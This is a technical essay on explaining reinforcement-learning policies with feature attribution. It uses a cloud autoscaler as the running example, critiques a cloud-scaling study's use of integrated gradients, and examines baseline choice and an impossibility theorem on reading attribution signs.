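Whether the policy prefers removing a machine to doing nothing depends on the difference between the two actions' values, and all of that difference comes from low use. Short waits raise both values equally, since delay penalties will be low either way. An engineer who attributed only the value of removal would find that short waits account for 1.1 of its 1.2 rise, and might wrongly conclude that the policy removes a machine because no tasks are waiting. Integrated gradients and Shapley values are both linear,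 so the engineer can get the attributions for the difference by subtracting those for doing nothing from those for removal.

The alternative action has to match the question. A controller that can remove a small, medium or large machine might remove a small one rather than none because utilization is low, and a small one rather than a large one because utilization isn't low enough. With a suitable baseline for each comparison, utilization would favor removing the small machine in the first and count against it in the second.

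Lin, Lam and Fern (2020), in *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions*, built such comparisons into the policy. Their network predicts what will follow each action in terms that people can understand, such as how much a lunar lander will use its main engine, and then computes Q-values from those predictions. To explain why one action has a higher value than another, they apply integrated gradients between the two sets of predictions, which gives the contribution of each predicted quantity to the difference. If there are many contributions, they report only the smallest set of positive ones that outweighs all the negative ones. For example, if the contributions were +0.30, +0.10, +0.05 and −0.25, they would report only the +0.30. For an autoscaler built this way, the explanation could show that removal has a higher value because the predicted bill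 is lower, but not which current inputs led to that prediction.

Actor-critic policies output probabilities that must add up to 1, so a feature can raise the probability of removing a machine just by making another action less likely. For example, a policy might add a machine with probability 0.5, remove one with probability 0.3 and do nothing with probability 0.2. If a feature rules out adding a machine and has no other effect, the remaining probabilities become 0.6 for removal and 0.4 for doing nothing. The probability of removal has doubled, and its lead over doing nothing has grown from 0.1 to 0.2, but removal is still 1.5 times as likely as doing nothing.

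The difference between the two logits avoids this problem because it equals the logarithm of that ratio. *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (2021) uses the same property to explain why a text classifier chose one label over another. Other work attributes action probabilities directly. *ReShap* (2026), a method for policies with many actions, computes Shapley values from these probabilities, and Rachum and colleagues define the contrast between two actions as the difference between their probabilities. I would use the difference in logits for the premise about removal.

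If the action is a quantity, such as the number of processor cores to assign, the engineer can attribute the quantity itself. Attributing the action's number doesn't work for a list of numbered options. If 0 means doing nothing, 1 means removing a machine and 2 means adding one, then the average of doing nothing and adding a machine is removing one. Beechey and colleagues point out that several earlier studies attributed discrete actions using such meaningless averages.

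### Features specific to the chosen action

In *Explain Your Move*, Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019) noticed the same problem in chess as with the short waits. In one position, the program Stockfish moves a white bishop to trap Black's rook and queen. White's own queen has no part in the tactic, but removing it changes the value of every move, so earlier saliency methods highlight it.

Their method, SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution), converts the Q-values into probabilities with the softmax function,

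P(a) = exp(Q(a)) ÷ Σ exp(Q),

where the sum runs over all the actions. It then measures Δp, the drop in the chosen action's probability when part of the input is removed. Adding the same amount to every Q-value leaves these probabilities unchanged, so a piece that affects all moves equally has a Δp of zero.

SARFA also lowers the score of features that change how the other actions compare with each other. It measures that change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence D, which is zero if two probability distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. The final score is

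S = 2KΔp ÷ (K + Δp), with K = 1 ÷ (1 + D).

This is the harmonic mean of K and Δp, and it is low if either of them is low.

Suppose the autoscaler assigns values of −2.6 to removing a machine, −2.8 to doing nothing and −3.1 to adding one. If replacing the short waits with their baseline value lowers all three values by 1.1, the probability of removal doesn't change (Δp = 0), so waiting time scores 0. If replacing the low utilization with its baseline lowers the value of removal by 0.1 and raises that of doing nothing by 0.1, the probability of removal falls from 0.412 to 0.374. D is about 0.001, and utilization scores 0.073.

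The penalty for affecting other actions isn't always desirable. In the chess example, a black pawn lowers the value of a different bishop move. This helps explain why Stockfish preferred its move to that alternative, but SARFA treats the pawn as irrelevant because it doesn't affect the value of the move Stockfish played. Low utilization might also make an autoscaler remove a machine mainly by lowering the value of keeping it. SARFA would give utilization a lower score for this, whereas the difference between the two Q-values would include the full effect.

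Puri and colleagues tested the maps on forty chess players, who solved 72% of puzzles with SARFA's maps, 57% with no map and 41% with maps from Greydanus and colleagues' method. SARFA's maps also better matched the pieces that three strong players had marked as important. Both results suggest that SARFA identifies what matters in a chess position. They are weaker evidence that SARFA shows what a policy relies on, because if a policy acted on a strange premise, a faithful map would highlight different pieces from those the experts marked.

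### Behavior, performance and value estimates

A feature can affect what a policy does, how well it does, or how well an observer would expect it to do. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek separate these in a framework called SVERL (Shapley Values for Explaining Reinforcement Learning), which they introduced in 2023 and extended in 2025. SVERL computes Shapley values for three different outputs:

- behavior, the probability of an action in a given state;
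- outcome, the total reward the policy can expect from that state, if it lacks some of the features whenever it is there but has all of them elsewhere;
- prediction, an estimate of that total reward, such as the critic's.

Beechey and colleagues illustrate the difference with a self-driving car that follows road signs. At the first junction, the sign points right and gives a distance of 10 miles. At the second, it points left and gives 2 miles. The car earns −1 for each turn and +10 for arriving, so its total is 8 from the first junction and 9 from the second. Turning left at the first junction would have led to a route of the same length. The results for the first junction are:

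| Output | No features known | Both known | Direction | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of turning right | 0.5 | 1 | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| Expected total reward | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Estimate of that reward | 8.5 | 8 | −0.25 | −0.25 |

The sign determines the turn, makes no difference to the reward, and lowers the estimate, because it reveals that the car is at the junction farther from its destination. (Distance gets as much credit as direction because SVERL normally fills in missing features from the states the policy visits, where either feature identifies the turn.)

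A premise is a claim about behavior, so the relevant attributions are those in the first row. Suppose an autoscaler removes machines purely because use is low. Its critic might still rely heavily on the clock, because at ten in the evening quiet hours lie ahead and the coming costs will be small. An engineer who attributed the critic's estimate to its inputs would find the clock near the top and might wrongly suspect that the policy depends on the time of day. Beechey and colleagues list several studies that applied SHAP to the value function, and warn against reading such results as explanations of behavior. In the video games that Greydanus and colleagues studied, the regions that mattered most to the actor were generally very different from those that mattered to the critic.

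Attributions of performance are also useful because they measure how much a dependence matters. If removing a machine and keeping it would cost about the same, utilization could determine the action and still have almost no effect on the expected reward. This small effect would not be evidence against the premise.

Exact SVERL attributions take a lot of computation because each set of features requires an average over the states the policy visits. The largest example in the 2025 paper is a version of Minesweeper with 16 features and about 175,000 states. Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, train one network to estimate what the policy would do with some features missing and another to output the Shapley values directly. They then divide any remaining discrepancy equally among the features so that the attributions add up to the correct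 total. Completeness therefore can't be used to detect errors in the calculation, as it can with integrated gradients, because the total is right even if the individual attributions are wrong.

### One decision or many

Each of these attributions describes a single decision, while a premise covers a range of states. A common way to summarize many decisions is to average the absolute values of each feature's attributions and rank the features by the result. The ranking shows which features the policy's output responds to most, but not in which direction.

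Compare policy A with a faulty policy C, which scores removal as vu and therefore removes machines when they are busy. With the same baseline as before, integrated gradients and Shapley values both give:

| State | A: utilization | A: group size | C: utilization | C: group size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle (u = 0.2, v = 0.8) | +0.195 | +0.195 | −0.195 | +0.105 |
| Busy (u = 0.8, v = 0.8) | −0.195 | +0.105 | +0.195 | +0.195 |
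| Average | 0 | +0.15 | 0 | +0.15 |
| Average of absolute values | 0.195 | 0.15 | 0.195 | 0.15 |

Utilization ranks first in both policies, with an average of 0.195. If the engineer saw only this ranking, they could not tell a policy that removes idle machines from one that removes busy ones.

Averaging the signed attributions over all states doesn't help, because the positive and negative values cancel. The zeros in the table depend on the choice of states, but Beechey and colleagues prove more generally that SVERL's attributions of behavior average to exactly zero for every feature if each state is weighted by how often the policy visits it. This happens because the attributions measure departures from the policy's average behavior, which cancel over all its states.

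Averaging only over states with similar values of the feature keeps the signs. Over idle states, the average for utilization is positive for policy A and negative for policy C. Rachum and colleagues propose a similar method but have not yet implemented it. The engineer would define a behavior as a number, such as the average probability of removing a machine over a chosen set of states, and then attribute that number to the features. To check whether low use leads to removal at any hour, the engineer would need at least two sets, one of idle states during the day and one of idle states at night, because an average over both could be positive even if the policy ignored utilization at night.

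## The cloud-scaling study and the problem of low readings

Małota and colleagues trained several autoscalers in a simulated cloud, computed integrated gradients for their decisions, and proposed the method as a check on a policy's premises. As far as they knew, no one had used it on learned controllers of cloud resources before. They describe two decisions in detail. One policy removed a large machine when it clearly shouldn't have, and another removed one when most machines were nearly idle. The attributions for the mistake are fairly easy to interpret, but those for the sensible removal would also fit a policy that ignores how busy the machines are.

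### The simulated cloud and its policies

The simulated workload is an evolutionary search for a neural network that recognizes handwritten digits, and its demand for machines varies as it runs. The researchers sped up simulated time and limited the number of steps per episode so that training would finish in a reasonable time. Policies trained this way can work outside the simulator. In earlier work from the same group, a PPO policy trained in simulation ran an evolutionary search on AWS at a total cost 0.7% lower than with threshold rules.

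The policy observes seven features, each on a scale from 0 to 1:

- the allocation ratio, which is the share of the available machines that are running;
- average CPU utilization, and its 90th percentile (the level that 90% of readings do not exceed);
- average memory utilization, and its 90th percentile;
- the total time tasks have waited in the queue, and the recent waiting time.

It can take seven actions: do nothing, or add or remove a machine in one of three sizes. Its reward is the negative of the bill described earlier.

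Małota and colleagues trained Q-networks with the DQN (deep Q-network) algorithm and actor-critic policies with PPO. Some of the networks were fully connected, so each unit took input from every unit in the previous layer. Others were convolutional and took the last 15 time steps as input, which gave them 7 × 15 = 105 inputs and 105 attributions per decision. Some of the PPO policies were also recurrent, so they carried a memory from one step to the next.

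The researchers attributed a Q-network's highest action value and, for PPO, the policy's output for the action it sampled. In both cases they attributed the chosen action's output alone, not the difference between it and an alternative's output.

### Two removals of a large machine

| | First removal | Second removal |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | DQN, fully connected | PPO, convolutional |
| CPU utilization | high | near zero |
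| Waiting time | long | near zero |
| Allocation ratio | low | high |
| Largest attributions | average and 90th-percentile CPU utilization | allocation ratio |
| Researchers' verdict | wrong | appropriate |

In the first case, few machines were running, they were busy, and tasks were queuing. The researchers write that a human operator would have done nothing or added machines. The attributions went mainly to the two CPU features, the ones the designers would want the policy to use. If those features count as reasons for removing machines, the policy uses the relevant feature in the wrong direction. An engineer who checked only whether CPU utilization had the highest attribution would have approved this decision.

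Another possibility is that high CPU utilization raised the values of all seven actions by similar amounts, as short waits did in the earlier example, without making the policy prefer removal. The researchers attributed only the value of removal, so they can't rule this out.

In the second case, the allocation ratio had been high for all 15 steps and every other feature was close to zero. The allocation ratio received most of the positive attribution. Total waiting time received a small negative one, so it counted slightly against removing a machine. The researchers conclude that the removal was appropriate because many machines were running and very few tasks were waiting. That is a good reason to remove a machine, but it doesn't quite match the attributions, since a nearly empty queue should count in favor of removal.

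The reward formula also leaves some doubt about the verdict because, as printed, it charges the same price for a machine of any size. If the simulator applied it literally, removing a small machine would have saved just as much as removing a large one and left more capacity for later.

### Averages, training and retraining

To summarize each policy, the researchers averaged the absolute values of its attributions over hundreds of decisions. The features that stood out were different for each policy:

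| Policy | Features with the largest average attributions |
|---|---|
| DQN, fully connected | average CPU, allocation ratio, 90th-percentile CPU |
| DQN, convolutional | average CPU, allocation ratio, total waiting time |
| Recurrent PPO, fully connected | allocation ratio |
| Recurrent PPO, convolutional | five of the seven features |

All four policies learned the same task from the same reward. The fully connected recurrent PPO policy looks most like policy B, which ignores utilization. These averages of absolute values don't show whether any policy uses CPU utilization in the right direction.

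The researchers also tracked the convolutional DQN policy's attributions during training. Before training, they were scattered over many features and time steps. By the end, only the allocation ratio, average CPU utilization and total waiting time had noticeable attributions, and only at the three most recent steps. The researchers suggest that a shorter history would be enough, which would make the network smaller and training faster.

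Finally, they tested whether a feature with a negligible attribution was unnecessary. They trained a new version of the fully connected recurrent PPO policy without recent waiting time as an input. It performed about as well as the original, and its average attributions were nearly the same.

This shows that a policy can learn the task without the recent waiting time, but not that the original policy ignored it. The original might have removed machines only when recent waits were short, and the new one might have learned to use the total wait instead, with much the same results. The similar attributions make this less likely. But the same method produced both sets of attributions, so anything that hid the original policy's use of the recent waiting time could also have hidden the new policy's use of the total wait.

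The test was also easy to pass. Sarpong and Commey describe a stricter version called ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), in which researchers remove the features with the largest attributions, retrain, and check whether performance falls further than after removing random features. Małota and colleagues removed one of the least important features and did not compare the result with removing a different one. For a policy that relies mainly on the allocation ratio, dropping any of several other features might have made no difference. A more direct test would be to give the original policy different values for the recent wait and see whether its actions change.

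### The claim about right premises

The paper concludes that integrated gradients can show whether "the decisions made by the policies were taken using the right premises". Its example is removing a machine when the use of available resources is low. As worded, this claim is about when a machine is removed, and it holds for the second removal, because CPU utilization was near zero.

Attributions are supposed to help with the "because" claim, but neither of the two removals shows a policy removing a machine because use is low. Use was high in the first, and in the second it was low but the attribution went to the allocation ratio. The engineer could conclude that the second policy ignores CPU utilization and acts on a premise its designers didn't intend, but the attribution could also be a side effect of the baseline.

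### Why a low reading can get no attribution

Integrated gradients multiplies a feature's average gradient by the difference between its actual value and its baseline value. If the two values are equal, the attribution is zero however strongly the policy depends on the feature. If every baseline is zero, a utilization of zero gets no attribution, even if it is the reason for the removal.

Policy A scores removal as v(1 − u) and policy B as v, where u is utilization and v is the share of the allowed machines that are running. With 90% of the machines running and all of them idle, u = 0 and v = 0.9, and both policies remove a machine with a score of 0.9. Against a baseline of u = 0 and v = 0, the attributions are

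A, utilization: (0 − 0) × (−0.45) = 0  
A, group size: (0.9 − 0) × 1 = +0.9  
B, utilization: (0 − 0) × 0 = 0  
B, group size: (0.9 − 0) × 1 = +0.9

The results are identical, even though A would keep every machine if they were busy and B would not. Both policies pass the check on the total, since 0 + 0.9 is the correct change in the score for each. Baseline Shapley values give the same four numbers, because switching utilization from its baseline value to its actual value changes nothing when both are zero.

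Now take as the baseline a group of the same size that is 90% busy, with u = 0.9 and v = 0.9:

A, utilization: (0 − 0.9) × (−0.9) = +0.81  
A, group size: 0  
B, utilization: 0  
B, group size: 0

This baseline clearly separates the two policies. Policy A's score rises from 0.09 in the busy group to 0.9 in the idle one, and the attribution assigns the whole rise to utilization. Policy B's score is 0.9 in both groups, so there is no change to attribute.

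If utilization is low but not zero, a zero baseline can reverse the sign. With u = 0.2 and v = 0.8, policy A's attributions are

utilization: (0.2 − 0) × (−0.4) = −0.08  
group size: (0.8 − 0) × 0.9 = +0.72

Utilization received +0.195 in the same state against the half-busy baseline from the previous section. Both figures are correct, because utilization of 20% is a reason to keep a machine when compared with 0% and a reason to remove one when compared with 50%. But an engineer who saw only the −0.08 could easily conclude that the policy wrongly treats low utilization as a reason to keep a machine.

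High readings don't have this problem. Policy C, which is faulty and scores removal as vu, removes a machine from a busy group with u = 0.9 and v = 0.9. Utilization receives an attribution of +0.405 against a zero baseline, which is half of the total. A zero baseline can therefore show that a policy removes machines because use is high, but not that it removes them because use is low.

The same thing happens with images, where zero usually means black. Alibi, a software library for explaining models, gives the example of a classifier that tells day photos from night photos. With a black baseline, the dark pixels get no attribution, though they are probably what identifies a night photo. *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (Goh, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2020) found that maps made with a zero baseline mostly failed to highlight dark objects.

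An experiment in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) shows the effect in a network that forecasts the Lorenz system, a simple model of chaos with known equations and three variables, x, y and z. The system circles around one of two lobes and occasionally crosses to the other. When x and y are both close to zero, a small change in either can determine which lobe comes next, and the network's gradients are largest there. Multiplying each variable by its gradient, a shortcut that amounts to using a zero baseline, gave x and y little attribution in this region, even though the forecast depends on them most there. Integrated gradients with the average state as the baseline also gave them little, because x and y average about zero.

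### The baseline in the cloud study

Małota and colleagues name neither their baseline nor their software library. Zero is a common baseline. *TIMING* (2025), a paper on explaining time-series models, describes it as typical in that field. It is also the default in Captum, a widely used library, when the user doesn't supply a baseline, according to the library's *Integrated Gradients* documentation.

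If the baseline was zero, we can learn very little about the role of CPU utilization from the attributions for the second removal. Every feature except the allocation ratio was close to zero, so the allocation ratio would have received nearly all the credit under almost any policy. For example, with u = 0.02 and v = 0.9, the attributions for utilization and group size are −0.009 and +0.891 under policy A, and 0 and +0.9 under policy B, a difference too small to see on a bar chart or a heat map.

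A zero baseline would also explain the odd sign for waiting time. Suppose the policy is less inclined to remove machines as waiting time grows, as it should be. A very short wait is then a slight reason against removal when compared with no wait, which gives a small negative attribution, but a reason for removal when compared with an average wait. The sign is therefore some evidence that the baseline was zero, or at least that its waiting time was lower than the actual one. It isn't conclusive, because a policy that responds to waiting time in the wrong direction could produce the same sign with a higher baseline.

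The second removal would be more informative with a different baseline, such as the average readings from training. If CPU utilization averaged around 50% in training, idle machines would be far from that baseline, and a small attribution to CPU utilization would be evidence that the policy hardly uses it.

The averages have the same weakness, because a feature that is usually low gets mostly small attributions against a zero baseline. Suppose policy A spends most of its time with u = 0.1 and v = 0.9. Against zero, the attributions are −0.045 to utilization and +0.855 to group size, a ratio of 1 to 19 in magnitude. Against the half-busy baseline, they are +0.28 each. The recurrent PPO policy seemed to rely on the allocation ratio alone, but that may be because it kept more machines than it needed, which left CPU utilization low most of the time.

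The finding that the convolutional DQN policy came to use only the latest three steps is better supported. A feature such as the allocation ratio had much the same range of values ten steps ago as it has now, so its distance from the baseline is similar at both times. If its attribution is large now and negligible ten steps ago, the difference must come mainly from the network. The drop from many features to three is less certain, partly because the paper doesn't say whether all the snapshots used the same set of observations. As a policy improves, it meets different situations, and the readings change along with the network.

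Sarpong and Commey argue that dependence on the baseline is a failure only if researchers leave the baseline unstated or present their result as the only correct one. Their checklist for studies that use attributions includes reporting the baseline or, if researchers sampled several, the distribution and the number of samples. One sentence reporting this in the cloud study would have settled how to interpret the second removal.

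### Matching the baseline to the question

*Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* describes a 2023 climate study by Mamalakis and colleagues in which three baselines gave three different and defensible answers. Their network estimates the average global temperature from a map of one year's temperatures. With a baseline of zero everywhere, the attributions for 2022 explain why the estimate is 15.4°C and not 0°C, and are spread broadly over the tropics and subtropics. With the 1850–1880 average as the baseline, the attributions explain why 2022 was warmer than the preindustrial period, and land and midlatitude oceans stand out. With a projection for 2025 as the baseline, the attributions explain a difference of only 0.3°C and are small everywhere.

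The premise "it removes a machine because use is low" compares low use with higher use, so the baseline should have higher use. The table compares several baseline options for the idle state u = 0, v = 0.9, using 50 steps along each line from baseline to input and one gradient computation per step.

| Baseline | A: utilization | B: utilization | Gradient computations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero (u = 0, v = 0) | 0 | 0 | 50 |
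| Average (u = 0.5, v = 0.5) | +0.35 | 0 | 50 |
| 200 sampled states, half idle and half busy (u = 0 or 0.9, v = 0.9) | +0.405 | 0 | 10,000 |
| Nearest undecided state | +0.16 | 0 | 50, plus a search |
| Same group, busy (u = 0.9, v = 0.9) | +0.81 | 0 | 50 |

The attribution to utilization is always zero for B, which never uses it. For A, the attribution is positive with every baseline except zero, but its size varies by a factor of five.

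An engineer can also learn more from a zero baseline without further computation. Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines for the Choice of the Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods*, recommend looking separately at the two numbers that integrated gradients multiplies together, the feature's distance from the baseline and the average gradient. For utilization in the idle state, the distance is 0 under both policies, but the average gradient is −0.45 for A and 0 for B, so A's removal score falls as utilization rises and B's doesn't respond to it. The average gradients don't add up to the change in the score, so they aren't shares of the decision. But the direction of a premise is how the score responds to the feature, and the sign of the gradient shows this more directly than the sign of the product.

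It also helps to attribute the removal score in busy states, where the policy keeps its machines. With u = 0.9 and v = 0.9, a zero baseline gives utilization an attribution of −0.405 under A and 0 under B. High utilization therefore lowers A's score for removing a machine, which is the other half of the same premise. Małota and colleagues' procedure would miss this because it attributes only the action the policy chose.

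### Average baselines

An average baseline takes no more computation than a zero baseline, and engineers sometimes use one unintentionally. If they subtract each feature's average before training, as is common, a zero input represents an average reading. But the cloud study's figures show features on a scale from 0 to 1, where zero would mean idle.

The main drawback of an average baseline is that it hides average readings, just as a zero baseline hides low ones. This matters less for the premise about removal, because low use is normally well below average. But if a service is idle most of the time, its average may be low enough to hide low use.

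The average state may also be one that rarely or never occurs. If a service runs at 20% utilization at night and 80% by day, its average of 50% could be a rare reading. The problem is worse for time of day, which engineers often encode as a point on a circle, using a sine and a cosine. Both average zero over a full day, which puts the baseline at the center of the circle, where it corresponds to no hour. No such input occurs in training, so the network's output there may be arbitrary.

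On images, an average baseline does seem to improve on zero. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) reports a test of integrated gradients on 500 ImageNet photos, scored by how the classifier's output changes as the highest-ranked pixels are added or removed. The score was 0.156 with a zero image as the baseline, 0.272 with an image of the average color and 0.304 with a blurred copy of the photo. Sarpong and Commey caution that such scores also depend on what the tester replaces the missing pixels with.

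### Sampled baselines

An engineer can draw many real states, compute the attributions against each one, and average the attributions instead of the states, so that every baseline is a state that occurred. *FRInGe* (2026) lists several similar methods, which average over baselines, construct sets of them, or weight some more than others.

Bardhan, Neeraj and colleagues (2024), in *Constructing sensible baselines for Integrated Gradients*, tried this on numerical features in particle physics. They trained a network to distinguish simulated collisions that produce a hypothetical heavy quark from ordinary background collisions. Zero made little sense as a baseline because some features can never be zero, and for others, such as an angle, zero is just another value. A single background collision wasn't ideal either, because it would hide any feature on which it resembled the collision being explained.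 So they averaged the attributions over 200 background collisions, about 20 from each of ten types.

To compare the resulting rankings, they retrained the network on only the highest-ranked features. The ranking from averaged baselines gave better accuracy than the ranking from a zero baseline when the network had fewer than about 15 features, and similar accuracy when it had more. This suggests that averaged baselines are better at finding features useful for the task. Like the retraining in the cloud study, this result is weaker evidence about which features the original network used.

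With 200 baselines and 50 steps each, one decision takes 10,000 gradient computations instead of 50. That is practical for a small network with seven inputs, but can take a long time for large networks or many decisions. Programs can instead compute the gradient at one random point on each line, which takes 200 computations but makes the result noisier.

For an autoscaler, the bigger problem is what the sample contains. In the table, half of the sampled states are busy, and policy A's attribution to utilization is +0.405. If only 5% were busy, the attribution would be about +0.04, because the idle baselines contribute nothing. A mostly idle service would produce a similar sample, and the engineer might then dismiss utilization as unimportant, although A depends on it just as much.

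Random noise can serve as the baseline when there is no suitable data. Goh and colleagues found that noise baselines identified the pixels that mattered to two image classifiers somewhat better than a zero baseline. Averaging over five noise images instead of one made the maps smoother but hardly any better at identifying those pixels. They point out that the network encountered nothing like noise or a black image in training.

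Some researchers compute attributions against two baselines and compare them. *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* (2026) does this for networks that detect depression from recordings of brain activity, using zero and random noise with the same average and variance as the training data. This only doubles the computation. For policy A, the attribution to utilization would be zero against the first baseline and positive against a busier one, so the engineer could conclude that the zero was due to the baseline. For policy B, it would be zero against both.

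### Contrasting baselines

A contrasting baseline is a state chosen because the policy acts differently there. Morasso and colleagues propose using the nearest state to which the network assigns equal probabilities for two classes, provided it lies within the range of the data. Their program starts from an example and moves it toward a random member of whichever class currently has the lower probability. The steps get smaller as the two probabilities approach 50%, and the program stops when they are equal. Repeating the search produces many such states, and the user takes the one closest to the input.

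Policy A is undecided when its score is 0.5. The closest such state to u = 0, v = 0.9 is roughly u = 0.21, v = 0.64. Against this baseline, utilization receives +0.16 and group size +0.24, so both helped raise the score above the threshold. Policy B is undecided at v = 0.5, and against that baseline group size receives the entire +0.4.

Morasso and colleagues intend all the attributions against the nearest undecided state to be positive, so the direction of the dependence has to come from the average gradient, which is about −0.77 for utilization under policy A. Which state is nearest depends on how the engineer scales the features, for example on whether an hour counts as a larger change than ten percentage points of utilization. Morasso and colleagues tested the method only on synthetic data with two classes. An autoscaler with seven actions would need a separate search for each alternative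 to the chosen one.

Another approach comes from medical imaging and similar uses, where a black or blurred image may mean nothing to a doctor. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) sets three conditions for a meaningful baseline. It should give the model almost no evidence for the class in question, be a realistic input, and be close to the original. For a patient with a disease, the baseline would be much the same patient without the disease.

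For the removal of an idle machine, the closest equivalent is a state with the same number of machines at the same hour, but with the machines busy. An engineer could look for such a state in the logs or construct one, though constructing one takes care because the features are connected. In the cloud study, raising average CPU utilization to 90% and leaving its 90th percentile at zero would describe an impossible state, because if at least 90% of the readings are zero, the average can't be above 10%. The engineer should change the two together and add up their attributions. If memory use and waiting times would realistically rise as well, part of the attribution will go to them instead of CPU utilization.

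This baseline takes little computation, but someone has to choose it, and it suits only one premise. Features that are the same in both states get no attribution, so group size receives 0 under policy A in the last row of the table, even though A depends on it. To check a premise about group size, the engineer would need a different baseline, one with fewer machines.

Sometimes no suitable contrast exists. Policy B removes a machine at v = 0.9 however busy the group is, so an engineer would never find a busy group of that size that B leaves alone. A failed search would be strong evidence against the premise.

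When the baseline differs from the actual state only in utilization, the attribution is the difference between two scores. For policy A it is 0.9 − 0.09 = 0.81, and the engineer can get it by running the policy twice, without computing gradients. Someone with the trained PPO policy could check the second removal in the cloud study the same way, by giving the policy the same 15 steps with CPU utilization raised to a busy level and seeing whether it still favors removing the large machine.

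## What the size and sign of an attribution do not show

Even with a suitable baseline, an engineer can easily misread an attribution. A positive attribution does not show that more of the feature would favor the action, and a zero attribution is not evidence enough to conclude that the feature does not matter.

### Positive attributions

Under Policy A, which scores removal as v(1 − u), utilization can already receive a positive attribution even though higher utilization lowers the score. At 20% utilization, against a baseline of 50%, its attribution was +0.195. An engineer can account for this by checking which side of the baseline the reading is on. Here the reading is below the baseline, so she would correctly conclude that lower utilization favors removal.

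The same reasoning fails for another policy, D, whose removal score depends only on utilization. The score is 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.2 at utilizations of 0%, 10%, 20% and 50%, and changes linearly between those points. Like policy A, D removes a machine when the score is above 0.5, so it removes one at 10% utilization. Against a baseline of 50%, utilization gets an attribution of 0.6 − 0.2 = +0.4, because a complete method must assign the whole change in score to the only feature.

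Policy D removes a machine only when utilization is between 5% and 35%. Its score falls as utilization drops below 20% and is only 0.4 at zero, so it keeps every machine when all of them are idle. Training could produce such a policy if total idleness was usually followed by a large batch of work. The engineer would again conclude that lower use favors removal and would expect an even idler group to lose a machine too, which is wrong when utilization is below 5%.

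The average gradient gave the right direction for policy A but gives the wrong one here. Along the line from 50% to 10%, the gradient is −2 for the first three quarters and +2 for the last quarter, so it averages −1, but at 10% it is +2. The attribution describes the whole distance from the baseline, while the engineer wants to know what would happen if the current utilization changed a little.

### Zero attributions

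With a baseline of 30% instead of 50%, policy D's attribution at 10% utilization is zero, because the score is 0.6 at both points. This differs from the zero-baseline effect, since the reading is well away from its baseline. Between the baseline and the reading, the score rises and then falls by the same amount, so the changes cancel. Utilization is still the only feature the policy uses, and a drop in utilization to zero would stop the removal.

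Integrated gradients and baseline Shapley values guarantee that a feature the policy never uses gets zero, so a nonzero attribution to the clock, if calculated accurately, proves that the policy uses the clock. A zero is much weaker evidence that it doesn't, because a feature the policy uses can also get zero.

People still infer from an attribution near zero that a feature has no effect, sometimes when the stakes are high. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites a study of cancer trials that computed Shapley values for the trials' eligibility criteria. The study's researchers took values close to zero to mean that a criterion had no effect on the hazard ratio, a measure of patients' survival.

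Averaging attributions over many decisions helps only partly. According to *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (2025), people commonly discard features whose average absolute SHAP values are small. Taking absolute values stops decisions from canceling each other out, but it can't undo cancellation within a single decision, as in policy D. By the paper's standard, a feature is safe to discard if it doesn't influence the output on the data. Designers checking a premise also want to know what the policy would do in states the data don't contain, such as a busy night.

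### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that failures like policy D's are possible for any attribution method that is both complete and linear. Linearity in their sense applies to models that are a sum of separate functions, one for each feature. It requires each feature to receive the attribution it would get if its function were the whole model. Integrated gradients and SHAP are both complete and linear.

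They treat the interpretation of an attribution as a hypothesis test. Suppose an engineer wants to know whether the removal score rises or falls with utilization between 0 and 20%. She sees only the attribution and gives an answer, possibly with some randomness. Specificity is her probability of being right when the score rises, and sensitivity is her probability of being right when it falls. Each is calculated for the policy on which she does worst. The theorem is

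specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Tossing a coin gives a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.5, and always answering "falls" gives a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0. Both strategies reach the limit without looking at the attribution, and no rule for interpreting the attribution can guarantee anything better.

The theorem has two assumptions. First, the baseline must include values outside the range the engineer is asking about, which is nearly always the case. Second, the set of possible policies must include ones that show either behavior inside that range and follow a few straight-line pieces outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size satisfy the second assumption. Many are built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged, so they compute functions made of linear pieces.

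The proof changes the policy on inputs the engineer doesn't examine. The table compares policy D with a policy E, whose score falls steadily as utilization rises.

| Policy | Score at 0 | Score at 10% | Score at 20% | Score at 50% | Attribution at 10%, baseline 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 | +0.4 |
| E | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | +0.4 |

Around 10% utilization, D's score rises with utilization and E's falls, but their attributions are the same. Any rule that uses only the attribution must treat the two policies alike. If it answers "falls" with probability p, it is right about E with probability p and right about D with probability 1 − p. These probabilities add up to 1, so for at least one of the policies the rule is right with probability at most 1/2. Including more policies cannot raise this worst-case probability.

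The general proof works the same way. For any behavior near the actual state and any attribution, Bilodeau and colleagues adjust the output at the baseline until the difference between the outputs at the actual state and the baseline equals that attribution. For a policy with many features, they make the constructed output depend on only one of them. Linearity and completeness then require the method to attribute the whole difference to that feature. There are infinitely many such pairs of policies.

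The plain gradient at 10% utilization distinguishes D from E, since it is +2 for D and −2 for E. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient can always show whether the output is sensitive to a feature if the changes are small enough. Complete and linear methods can fail however small the changes are, because they also depend on the model's behavior at the baseline. But the gradient is not a reliable guide to the effect of large changes, such as raising utilization from 10% to 80%.

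### How often the sign misleads

A worst case might be rare, so Bilodeau and colleagues also calculate how often the sign is wrong in a very simple class of models. Each has one input and the form

f(x) = axⁿ − x,

where n is at least 2 and a is drawn at random from a standard normal distribution. For suitable baselines, the sign of the attribution at x = 1 disagrees with the sign of the slope there for between a quarter and half of the models.

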